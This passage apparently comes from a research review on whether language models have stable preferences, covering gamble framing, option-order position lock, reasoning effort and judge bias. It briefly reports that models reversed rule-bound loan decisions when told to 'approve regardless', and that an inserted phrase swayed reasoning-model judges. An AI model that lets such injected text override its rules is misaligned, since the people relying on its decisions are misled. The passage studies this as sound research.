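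In other cases the dispute is about the facts as well as the word. The model that names the option with the largest dollar figure also has a lasting disposition, but it isn't a preference for the gamble, because it persists when the gamble becomes the worse bet. Likewise, a rule for comparing expected payoffs may amount to a preference for more money, but it gives no reason to think that the model values either worship or frogs. The dispositional reply therefore works only when the disposition follows the outcomes rather than incidental text. Experiments can test which of these a given model's answers follow.

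In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-desire" if people can interpret its behaviour as desiring something, whether or not the desire is real. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds such terms useful for saying, for example, that the model Claude seems to care about animal welfare. He also notes that Chalmers admits the definition is a stipulation, not a theory of desire. But even a quasi-desire requires some invariance, because a model that changes its choice whenever the labels change is hard to interpret as desiring either option.

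Chalmers also questions whose preference it would be. He argues that what a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not as the underlying model. If so, twenty fresh samples come from twenty such entities. Their agreement shows that the network reliably produces entities that choose alike, but none of them has kept a preference over time. Defenders of the stable-utility account can attribute the lasting values to the network instead. That seems reasonable, but the claim is then closer to saying that a family has values than that a person does.

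### Observations that separate the accounts

The accounts make different predictions about four kinds of observation.

| Observation | Lasting utilities | Recomputing from relevant content | Leaning on irrelevant text | Recognising the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The choice has no calculable answer | Steady, except between options of similar value | Less steady than on gambles | Steady only while the loaded words or labels stay the same | No effect, unless the dilemma is famous too |
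| The answer format changes | Choices, prices and ratings give one ranking | Rankings may differ, because each format invites its own calculation | Rankings differ if the new format alters the text the model relies on | The model follows published results for each format |
| One option improves in steps | One switch, towards the improved option | One switch, where the stated facts imply it | No switch, or a switch when the text changes but the outcome does not | The familiar answer persists until the question stops resembling the original |
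| The model does another task | The preference affects behaviour without a reminder | It carries over only where the same facts appear | It does not carry over reliably | It does not carry over |

A model might waver on a dilemma with no calculable answer, such as one between worship and endangered frogs, because it values the two options almost equally, while one of two gambles is plainly better. To control for this, researchers should choose gambles and dilemmas on which the model is about equally decisive under a single wording, then reword both. If its answers to the dilemmas are less stable, that favours the view that it works out its answers to the gambles afresh from the payoffs. If they are just as stable, loaded words such as "endangered" could still be keeping them so, which is why the rewordings must replace such words as well as rearrange them.

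A change of format can alter answers even when the preference stays the same. People and models may use a ten-point scale differently from a price, so the fair test is whether the formats rank the options in the same order. Format effects can be large. When Doudkin asked simulated respondents to tick every option that applied, 66 of the 128 options across the main comparisons received no ticks, but none received a probability of zero when Doudkin asked for the probability of each option instead. In people, the best-known disagreement between formats is that they may choose one option yet put a higher price on the other, which Slovic traces partly to prices drawing attention to the money at stake.

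Improving an option can expose a model that relies on irrelevant text, but an orderly response to the improvement is weaker evidence of lasting values than it appears. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's observation that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a product as its price rose. Their own participants asked for more money to listen to longer noises, but an irrelevant number set the amount they started from. An experiment on a model should therefore measure the point at which the choice switches as well as the direction. If a stray figure earlier in the prompt moves that point from $60 to $75, the model is responding to both the improvement and the stray figure.

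Testing a preference with a different task gives the widest separation from the original question, because the experimenter can leave out the cues that question contained. Ariely and colleagues did something similar with people. In one experiment, social security numbers again moved the price that participants put on the noise. But when the participants then ranked the noise among eleven annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding a carton of milk spoiled, the numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. The participants may have had a fairly stable sense of how annoying the noise was but no stable idea of its price. A model could likewise name a steady price for avoiding some kind of work, yet turn that work down no more often than any other when an ordinary user asks for it.

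## Reworded options and gain-loss framing

Two studies disagree about whether reasoning makes a model's choices less sensitive to presentation. When Ge and colleagues had models choose between gambles, reasoning models gave much the same answers whatever the order of the options, the framing or the explanation requested, but conversational models did not. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave models management decisions and found no sign that reasoning made their choices less sensitive. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, so the choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

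### Three pairs of gambles

All the questions in the gambling study come from three pairs of options.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The pairs resemble those in classic experiments but don't copy them, so a model is less likely to recognise the question. They also distinguish between a few simple rules for choosing. A model that always picks the larger prize chooses the option with the higher expected payoff in the first two pairs but not in the third. One that always picks the likelier prize does so only in the third.

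Each pair has a second version in which the amounts are losses. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, and asked the models to answer with a letter alone, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. They either stated the odds or replaced them with a history listing 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. This made 324 questions, 288 of them with histories, and each model answered every question ten times. The 20 models were seven frontier systems, seven smaller open models and six checkpoints saved during the training of Olmo 3.

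Ge and colleagues compared the models' choice rates with those of 360 American adults and a hypothetical payoff maximiser, which always takes the option with the higher expected payoff. Among the frontier models, the reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) formed one cluster and the conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) formed another. Correlations exceeded 0.8 within each cluster and were typically about 0.6 or lower between them. The reasoning models' correlations with the payoff maximiser ranged from 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' were all below 0.5 and the human participants' was 0.14. No frontier model chose much like people did, though Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

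The open models split in the same way. The clusters persisted when the researchers resampled the answers 1,000 times (p < 0.001) and when they varied the opening words of the prompt for eight of the models. Resampling accounts for chance variation in the answers but not for the choice of gambles, and there were only three pairs.

A correlation near 1 means that a model favours the better option nearly equally strongly across the questions, because the payoff maximiser's rates are all 0 or 1. The expected payoffs in the first pair differ by about 1%, so a model whose answers reflected strength of preference would be close to indifferent there and much firmer on the second pair. Equal firmness on both looks more as if the model calculates the expected payoffs and picks the larger. However, a model with fixed utilities and very little randomness would behave the same way.

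The order of the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models' choices. It strongly affected the conversational models, some of which may have been in position lock. All the models were fairly decisive, especially the reasoning models, and people were much less so. But the human score pools everyone's answers, so a group of people who each feel sure of their choice will look indecisive if they disagree.

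Requests for an explanation had less effect on reasoning models overall. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math-7B hardly changed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted in much the same way as the conversational models. Two of the larger open reasoning models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think, changed considerably when asked for mathematics. Most conversational models moved closer to the payoff maximiser when they had to add one sentence, but often moved back when they had to add mathematics, so asking them for mathematics did not make them choose like reasoning models.

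### Gains turned into losses

The study's gain-loss test is not a rewording in the usual sense. An 80% chance of winning 5,000 and an 80% chance of losing 5,000 are different prospects, so a consistent chooser has no reason to pick the same letter for both. Ge and colleagues allow for this by expecting the choice to reverse. If p is the rate of choosing a given option, then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gains) − (1 − p(losses))|.

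Someone who maximises expected payoff should reverse their choice when the amounts change from gains to losses. In the second pair, they would take the gamble for gains but accept the certain loss of 3,500. Other choosers with settled preferences can score very differently on the same pair.

| Chooser | Choice with gains | Choice with losses | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher expected payoff | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
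| Always avoids risk | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |
| Always takes the gamble | Gamble | Gamble | 0 |
| Avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |

A person who prefers a certain amount to a gamble, whether winning or losing, has a stable attitude to risk and scores zero. The pattern in the last row, which Tversky and Kahneman made famous as a human departure from rational choice, gets the maximum score. This scoring may explain a result that Ge and colleagues call surprising, that gain-loss framing appeared to influence people much less than it influenced conversational models.

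The reasoning models' high frame consistency therefore shows that they reverse their choices as a payoff maximiser would. These gambles do not test description invariance, which is whether a model chooses the same way when the same final amounts are described first as gains from nothing and then as losses from a larger sum. The conversational models' low scores could reflect either caution or instability. There is separate evidence of instability for GPT-4.1, whose choices between stated losses are almost random according to a model fitted to its answers.

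### Odds that the model has to infer

When a prompt gives a history of past payoffs instead of stating the odds, the model has to estimate the odds by counting how often each payoff occurs, or else average the list. Every frontier model chose less like a payoff maximiser when histories replaced stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 shifted only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more, and the conversational models shifted a lot.

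Reasoning did less to prevent shifts among the open models. Nearly all of them shifted sharply, including the reasoning models. Those with around 30 billion parameters shifted more sharply than those with seven billion, but were closer to the payoff maximiser. The open reasoning models were still generally closer to it than their conversational counterparts. In slides for a talk on the study, Ge and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only explicit probabilities may overstate models' rationality.

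A history also restates the odds only approximately, because 20 draws seldom reproduce the probabilities behind them. In the first pair, the option with the lower expected payoff would have the higher average in nearly half of all 20-draw histories by chance. A model that averaged the payoffs correctly would then choose that option and appear to have changed its preference. Many models came closer to the payoff maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20. This is consistent with sampling error, because a longer list is a better guide to the odds. It also makes it unlikely that the models had trouble handling the length of the prompt.

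The recomputation account predicts that invariance will weaken when the figures are harder to extract. But a model with stable utilities could also misjudge the odds, and its choices would then drift in the same way. The histories therefore do little to separate the accounts, though they show that open reasoning models are much less consistent when the figures aren't stated.

### Which stage of training makes the difference

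To describe the choices in more detail, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risky options, to each model's answers. One parameter, σ, sets how the value of money changes with the amount, and another distorts the odds. Two more, written β, set how firmly the model prefers the better option among gains and among losses:

probability of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

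If the values of the two options differ by 0.01, a model with a β of 27 picks the better option 57% of the time, while a model with a β of 1,000 picks it almost every time. The estimated β is 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on stated gains and 1,000, the highest the fit allows, for GPT-5.1.

When the odds were stated, the fitted model predicted the choices of reasoning models much better than those of their conversational counterparts. The correlation between predicted and actual choices was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It was 0.57 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.99 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and among the 7B Olmo 3 models it was 0.73 for Instruct and 1.00 for Think. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the clusters.

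The fit can predict choices well without recovering the model's utilities. For GPT-5.1, the main estimate of σ is 0.87, but the 95% interval runs from 1.28 to 1.35. The estimate is below 1, which means that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before, while the whole interval is above 1, which means that it counts for more. Very different curves can apparently reproduce the same choices, because three pairs of gambles with stated odds do little to constrain the curve. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

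Olmo 3's developers released checkpoints from successive training stages, so the stages can be compared. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check. The table gives the correlation between fitted and actual choices after each stage.

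| Model | Odds | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Stated | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Histories | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Histories | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Histories | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

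Ge and colleagues find no systematic effect of preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning may be the main source of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. The figures for questions with stated odds support this, since the Think models became no more predictable after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage.

The smaller Think model's correlation jumped from 0.61 to 0.96 with preference optimisation, and its β for gains rose from about 22 to 1,000. The larger model's correlation showed no comparable jump, so this may be peculiar to one checkpoint. It could also mean that later training helps a small model when it has to work out the odds for itself.

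The Instruct model's developers built it by further fine-tuning the Think model's first checkpoint, and its choices were less predictable than that checkpoint's. Either the new examples undid something in the network, or the model chose differently because it no longer wrote out its reasoning. Comparing the two can't separate these explanations, since they differ both in training and in what they write before answering.

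### Thirty management decisions

Kraishan asked whether reasoning makes models less prone to six biases found in people. Anchoring pulls an estimate towards a number someone has mentioned. Framing and loss aversion concern how people treat gains and losses, and escalation of commitment means continuing with a project because of what it has already cost. Availability means judging by what comes easily to mind, and confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes. Anchoring, availability and confirmation bias mainly affect estimates and beliefs, so only about half of the study concerns preferences directly.

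For each bias, Kraishan drew five items at random from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Each item describes a management decision in a control version and in a version that contains the manipulation. The models answered on a scale of seven or eleven numbered options, ten times per version and reasoning setting, for 12,350 calls in all. The bias score for an item is

s = k × (mean answer with the manipulation − mean control answer) / (number of options − 1),

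where k is +1 or −1 and makes a shift in the human direction positive. If the manipulation moves the average answer from 5 to 7 on an eleven-point scale, in the direction it would move people, s is 2/10, or 0.2. The size of s, ignoring its sign, measures how far the model departs from invariance.

Kraishan tested seven models from four families. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. Reasoning cannot be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3's thinking model, so Kraishan compared them with related non-reasoning models.

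In all four families, the reasoning model's scores were slightly higher than its counterpart's. The pooled difference was +0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074 (p = .157), so the data do not establish that reasoning worsens the scores. The interval also excludes an average reduction of more than 0.01, so any general benefit is probably small. Scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 in the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen families.

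### Requested and actual reasoning

Kraishan also asked whether bias declines as a model reasons more. He requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to different companies' models. The average number of reasoning tokens used was very different from the number requested.

| Ceiling requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking |
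|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed under each token ceiling, and well under the larger ones. OpenAI's models accept an effort level rather than a token limit, so OpenRouter converted each ceiling to a level, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three positive settings. The other two models were not held to the ceilings, and 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling. A study that recorded only the requested ceilings would have reported four levels of reasoning for GPT-5.1 instead of two.

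Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of reasoning tokens each model used. No model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning grew. Only Claude's reasoning varied substantially in length, from none to several hundred tokens, and its estimated change in bias per doubling was +0.003, indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's bias rose slightly, but that result amounts to a comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no clear trend, and neither had a condition without reasoning. These results don't show whether bias would change if a model reasoned for tens of thousands of tokens.

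DeepSeek-R1 regularly used more than 1,024 tokens on Kraishan's decisions, but Ge and colleagues limited each answer in the gambling study to 1,024. They calculated choice rates from valid answers only, so if the limit included reasoning tokens, it may have excluded the gambles on which R1 reasoned longest. Those gambles may not be typical of the rest.

### The five framing items

Five items are enough to detect only a large and consistent effect. Even if all five shift in the same direction, a test that counts only directions gives p = .063, above the usual threshold of .05. A test that uses the sizes of the shifts can reach significance, but only if the shifts are similar. The loss-aversion items had the largest average shift in the study (−0.586), but they varied so much that the result was not significant (p = .256).

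The framing items did agree, with an average score of −0.336 (95% interval from −0.403 to −0.245; p = .010 after correction for testing six biases) and a negative average in all seven models. That is a shift of more than three points on an eleven-point scale, in the opposite direction to the human shift. More reasoning did not reliably change the effect. Kraishan takes this to mean that both reasoning and non-reasoning models answer inconsistently across the two frames, but in a different way from people.

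Kraishan reports that Knipper and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, more resistant to framing than other models, with no similar advantage on other biases. The framing result may arise because a model that shifts in the opposite direction from humans will appear resistant if researchers look only for shifts in the human direction.

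A uniform reversal of this size still needs checking, because Malberg and colleagues found that models on the same benchmark tended to shift as people do. Kraishan suggests that newer models, repeated sampling or the small selection of items could explain the contrast. A scoring error could also explain it. Some items number the options in reverse in the manipulated version, and the analysis has to undo this. A model that gives the same answer both times might choose option 8 in one version and option 4 in the other, and a coding error would then give it a score of −0.4 or +0.4 despite its perfect consistency. Kraishan followed the benchmark's instructions for reversing the scale, and nothing shows that those instructions were wrong, but an error in this step would affect every model.

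A related doubt is whether the models' reversal on the five loss-aversion items is a failure of invariance. Kraishan hypothesises that a chooser who maximised expected value would reverse in the same way. Such a chooser would answer both versions alike if they offered the same expected values. If the hypothesis is right, then the versions differ in something that matters to the decision, and the reversal is not a failure of invariance. These items account for roughly a third of all the bias the study measured, so the pooled comparison depends considerably on how one interprets them.

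### Whether the answer can be calculated

The two studies' results may differ because reasoning makes a model's choices invariant when the model can calculate an answer, as it can with gambles, but has little effect when the model has to weigh considerations with no common scale. This is an inference that neither study was designed to test. It fits the weaker results on histories, where the calculation is harder. It also fits the loss-aversion items, if the models were maximising expected value there too and the scoring counted this as bias.

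*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional stories would change models' decisions about loans, medical care and education when the models had fixed rules to follow. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672, and the rules require 680. The researchers added either a vivid account of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length about something like a botanical garden. Across eight models, the stories had almost no effect. The standardised difference in approval rates was 0.003, which is less than a fifth of a percentage point when approval rates are near 50%. When the researchers changed the facts that the rules depend on, such as raising the score to 700, the decisions changed as they should in 82% of cases, so the models were still responding to the prompt.

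The models stayed steady even without an instruction to ignore the stories. But seven of the eight reversed their decisions when the prompt told them to approve regardless, so even when a question has a determinate answer, some kinds of added text can change a model's decision. Chun and Elkins link the steadiness to instruction tuning, not to reasoning. A model may be able to compare two numbers without written steps but need them to multiply odds by payoffs.

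Wording alone can change a model's choice when there is no agreed way to calculate the answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two versions of a vote on which lives depend. In both, anyone who picks A survives, and anyone who picks B dies unless enough others also pick B. One version says that choosing A guarantees survival, while the other says that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second. The rules determine what happens to the chooser but not how much weight to give other people's survival, and each wording draws attention to a different concern. The results are grouped by model family and do not separate reasoning models from non-reasoning ones, so they are evidence about this kind of question but not about whether reasoning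 helps.

The answer format is another possible explanation. Ge and colleagues recorded a choice between two letters, while Kraishan recorded a position on a scale. A model whose support for a project falls from 9 to 7 on an eleven-point scale might still approve the project both times, so a forced choice could miss a shift that a scale would detect. An experiment could separate the explanations by placing one of the gambles in a management story and describing the same final amounts as gains and then as losses. Some samples would ask for a choice and others for a rating. Adding matching stories without figures would test whether the calculation matters, and running the same model with reasoning on and off would test whether the reasoning matters.

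## Reordered options and repeated sampling

Swapping the order of two options is a cleaner test of consistency than turning gains into losses, because the facts of the question stay the same. Ge and colleagues found that order barely affected reasoning models' choices between gambles, where a model can calculate an answer. The models appear less consistent on dilemmas that have no calculable answer, and a common correction for order can hide this inconsistency.

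### How averaging hides a position lock

Won and colleagues wrote 18 short dilemmas in Korean, each setting one value against another, such as consistency against mercy or candour against care. They kept the two options similar in length and asked for a single-letter answer. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order.

One dilemma sets fairness against overall benefit. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 samples with the options in one order and in all 20 with the options swapped. Because B meant fairness in one order and overall benefit in the other, Opus chose each value 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5, also from Anthropic, changed its letter when the options were swapped and chose fairness in 93% of samples.

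Let P be the share of a model's samples, over both orders, that choose a given value, such as fairness. Here P is 0.5 for Opus, as it would be for an indifferent model. Won and colleagues summarise a model's choices with an index they call extremity:

extremity = the average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|.

The index runs from 0, when P is 0.5 on every dilemma, to 1, when the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma. A low score can mean indifference, a weak preference or a position lock, and the index can't distinguish them.

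The researchers therefore also report a position-lock fraction, the share of dilemmas on which the model mostly chooses the same letter in both orders. Even splits between the letters don't count. Across the nine models, extremity and the lock fraction correlate at −0.986. Won and colleagues point out that this is mostly arithmetic, because a locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity.

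An indifferent model will produce some locks by chance. With 20 samples per order, it splits evenly 17.6% of the time and favours A and B 41.2% of the time each. It therefore favours the same letter in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or in about six of 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 18 locks and Opus 4.8 had 11 (p ≈ 0.017), both more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 had nine (p ≈ 0.12), which might be due to indifference.

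Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 on extremity overall, which suggests mild preferences, but it scored 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven. The 0.62 probably overstates the strength of its preferences somewhat, because the model may really have had only weak preferences on some of the excluded dilemmas.

### Software and reasoning

Won and colleagues obtained these first results using the software people typically use with each model. They ran the Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program, and DeepSeek in a general-purpose agent program that allowed few tokens. They then sent the dilemmas directly to the developers' servers, first with reasoning off and then with reasoning permitted (at maximum effort for the Claude models).

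| Model | Measure | Original software | Direct access, reasoning off | Direct access, reasoning permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
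| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

For both Claude models, extremity rose only when the software changed, before reasoning was turned on. Allowing reasoning then left Opus's extremity score about the same and lowered Sonnet's. The lock fraction fell at both steps, but more with the software change. The fall in DeepSeek's lock fraction from 1.00 to 0.22 can't be split between the two steps, because with direct access the model returns an empty answer unless it has tokens to reason with.

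Software can affect a model's choices because it may add its own instructions to the user's question. When the researchers added a generic set of such instructions to questions sent directly to the models, Opus's choice rates moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. The instructions also stopped Opus from refusing to answer, which it had done in about one sample in ten without them. But they did not reproduce the choices Opus made through Claude Code, so the cause of the original locks is still unclear.

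The direct-access scores omit refusals, which complicates the comparison. If Opus tended to refuse when it was undecided, the remaining answers would make it look more committed than it was. Refusals can also be mis-scored as position locks. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of 40 samples of one dilemma, and an early version of the scoring program read a stray "A" or "B" in the refusals as a choice and recorded a position lock.

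The second step, from 0.39 to 0.22 for Opus, is weak evidence that reasoning helps. It is a change from seven locked dilemmas to four, and an indifferent model would average six. Opus also seldom reasoned when reasoning was optional. It did so in only 127 of 720 samples (17.6%), and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. Sonnet 5 reasoned in 83% of samples, and its locked dilemmas fell from five to three. Haiku 4.5, run with a fixed reasoning budget, reasoned in every sample, but it started with only two locked dilemmas and still had one afterwards. All three changes are in the direction expected if reasoning reduced position lock, but each involves only a few dilemmas.

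### More effort and newer models

Won and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of a later model, Claude Opus 5, using English versions of the dilemmas. They took 720 samples at each of five effort levels.

| Effort | Samples with reasoning | Extremity | Locked dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.947 | 1 of 18 |
| Medium | 0 | 0.961 | 0 of 18 |
| High | 24 | 0.956 | 1 of 18 |
| Extra high | 81 | 0.925 | 0 of 18 |
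| Maximum | 157 | 0.936 | 0 of 18 |

Effort changed how often the model reasoned but had no visible effect on what it chose. The share of A answers also stayed between 47.9% and 51.0%, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a model with strong preferences on every dilemma will still answer A about half the time when the options swap places.

Opus 5 had almost no position lock, even at low effort, and at maximum effort it still answered without reasoning 78% of the time. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning would help a model that has a lock. But it shows that a recent model can choose the same option in either order without writing out reasoning, on questions it can't settle by calculation. On the recomputation account, that consistency must come from cues the network can use in a single step.

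A further run tested four Claude models in Korean, with reasoning explicitly requested at maximum effort. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 each had four locked dilemmas, and Opus 5 had three. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had the same number of locks even though Opus 4.8 reasoned in about a fifth of its samples on this kind of run and Sonnet 4.6 in 99%. Opus 5 reasoned in 68% of samples, far more often than in the English experiment, but had more locks. The two experiments differed in both language and the request for reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show that reasoning increased position lock. But these results would be surprising if reasoning reliably removed it. Some of the remaining locks may be chance results on dilemmas where the model had no strong preference.

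### Step-by-step prompts

Buchanan and Foster found that asking a model to reason can increase position bias. In their portfolio task, they describe the gap between the scores of the two answer letters as

score of A − score of B = α + κ × (value of A − value of B).

The value of a portfolio is its expected return in percentage points, minus a penalty for risk. κ measures how strongly a difference in value moves the scores, and α is the advantage an option gets from being option A. Both were estimated for four small open models, first when the models answered directly and then when they were told to explain their reasoning before choosing. The last two columns show α divided by κ.

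| Model | α, direct | α, step by step | κ, direct | κ, step by step | α/κ, direct | α/κ, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 0.249 | 0.260 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 0.311 | 0.608 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The bias grew in three models and reversed in the fourth. For two portfolios of equal value, the estimates imply that Llama would choose A 54% of the time when answering directly and 93% of the time after reasoning.

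More deterministic choices don't fully explain the increase in any of the four models. If reasoning only made choices more deterministic, by multiplying every gap between the scores by the same factor, the ratio α/κ would stay the same. This ratio, which gives the value of being listed first in points of risk-adjusted return, grew in size in all four. Llama's κ rose nearly fivefold but its α rose fifteenfold, so more deterministic choices explain only part of the change. In Gemma they explain almost none of it, because κ hardly moved.

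The evidence for the reversal in Qwen3 is weaker. Without reasoning, its α was 0.30 on the main set of portfolio pairs but about −1 on randomly drawn pairs, so changing the pairs alone can shift the estimate almost as much as the step-by-step prompt did. The estimates of α with reasoning are also reported without margins of error. The equation assumes that the scores respond in proportion to value, which may fit poorly once a model has written its conclusion.

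A larger α matters mainly for close choices. When the models answered directly, position determined 42% of choices between portfolios of equal estimated utility and 14% of choices where one portfolio offered more return for more risk. It determined none of the choices where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that written reasoning may also make a model's choice depend on the path the reasoning takes, or may rationalise a choice the model has already made based on an option's position. They tested the effect of telling models to reason, mostly on models without reasoning training, so their results don't show that reasoning models share the problem.

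### Reasoning models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* that reasoning models used as judges tend to prefer whichever answer comes last. They gave five models pairs of answers from four datasets in which one answer in each pair is marked as preferred, and checked how often the models picked that answer when it came first and when it came second. A judge with no position bias would pick it equally often in either position.

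| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3, preferred answer first | DeepSeek-V3, preferred answer second | DeepSeek-R1, preferred answer first | DeepSeek-R1, preferred answer second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca-DPO | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py-DPO | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy-DPO | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did better on all four datasets when the preferred answer came second, by an average of 11 percentage points. Its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, had the same bias about three times as strongly, with an average difference of 34.5 points.

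The study's other pair is Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On Emerton-DPO, plain Llama did 25 points better when the preferred answer came first, while the reasoning version did 11 points better when that answer came second. The reasoning version's bias was smaller and in the opposite direction, so the results support the claim that these reasoning models lean towards the last answer, but not the claim that reasoning makes judges more sensitive to order.

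Wang and colleagues also measured how often a judge kept its original verdict when they fixed the position of the preferred answer. Averaged over the four datasets and both positions, DeepSeek-V3 kept it 85% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 82%. So R1 leaned less towards one position but changed its verdict slightly more often. This could happen if some of R1's changes were random and cancelled out in the averages.

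Reasoning models also seem to respond to irrelevant text. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers made them more likely to prefer the later one. The phrase resembles the way a reasoning model begins to correct itself, so the model may treat the answer that follows as the correction.

### Order, word and verdict in yes-no questions

Someone who answers yes to "Do you approve?" should answer no to "Do you oppose?" Language models often give the same answer to both. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, identifies three possible causes. A model may favour the word "yes" or "no", favour whichever word the prompt prints first or last, or tend to accept or reject whatever the question proposes. An ordinary yes-no question can't distinguish between these causes.

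Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, 18 of which form the main comparison. Each dilemma offers one course of action that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and another that keeps to the rule. The basic unit is a pair of questions that differ in one respect. In the first question, answering "yes" supports the greater-good course, and in the second, answering "no" supports it. If p₊ and p₋ are the rates at which the model supports that course in the two questions, then

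z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋.

z measures the model's stance on the dilemma, and b measures how strongly it favors the word "yes". A model that always answers yes has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so its z is 0 and its b is 1. The same formulas apply to the letters A and B. In that case, the size of z is a dilemma's contribution to the extremity index, and averaging removes b. When Opus 4.8 answered B forty times, z was 0 and b was −1.

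To separate the word from its position, Huang asked each pair of questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. If b is d₁ in the first case and d₂ in the second, then

word pull = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position pull = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, d₁ was −0.91, the largest value in the study. This is the sum of a word pull of −0.70, towards "no", and a position pull of −0.21, towards the word printed last. When "no" came first, the two pulls opposed each other, so the formulas give a d₂ of −0.49. Some of this model's answers were unreadable, so the sizes are less certain than the direction.

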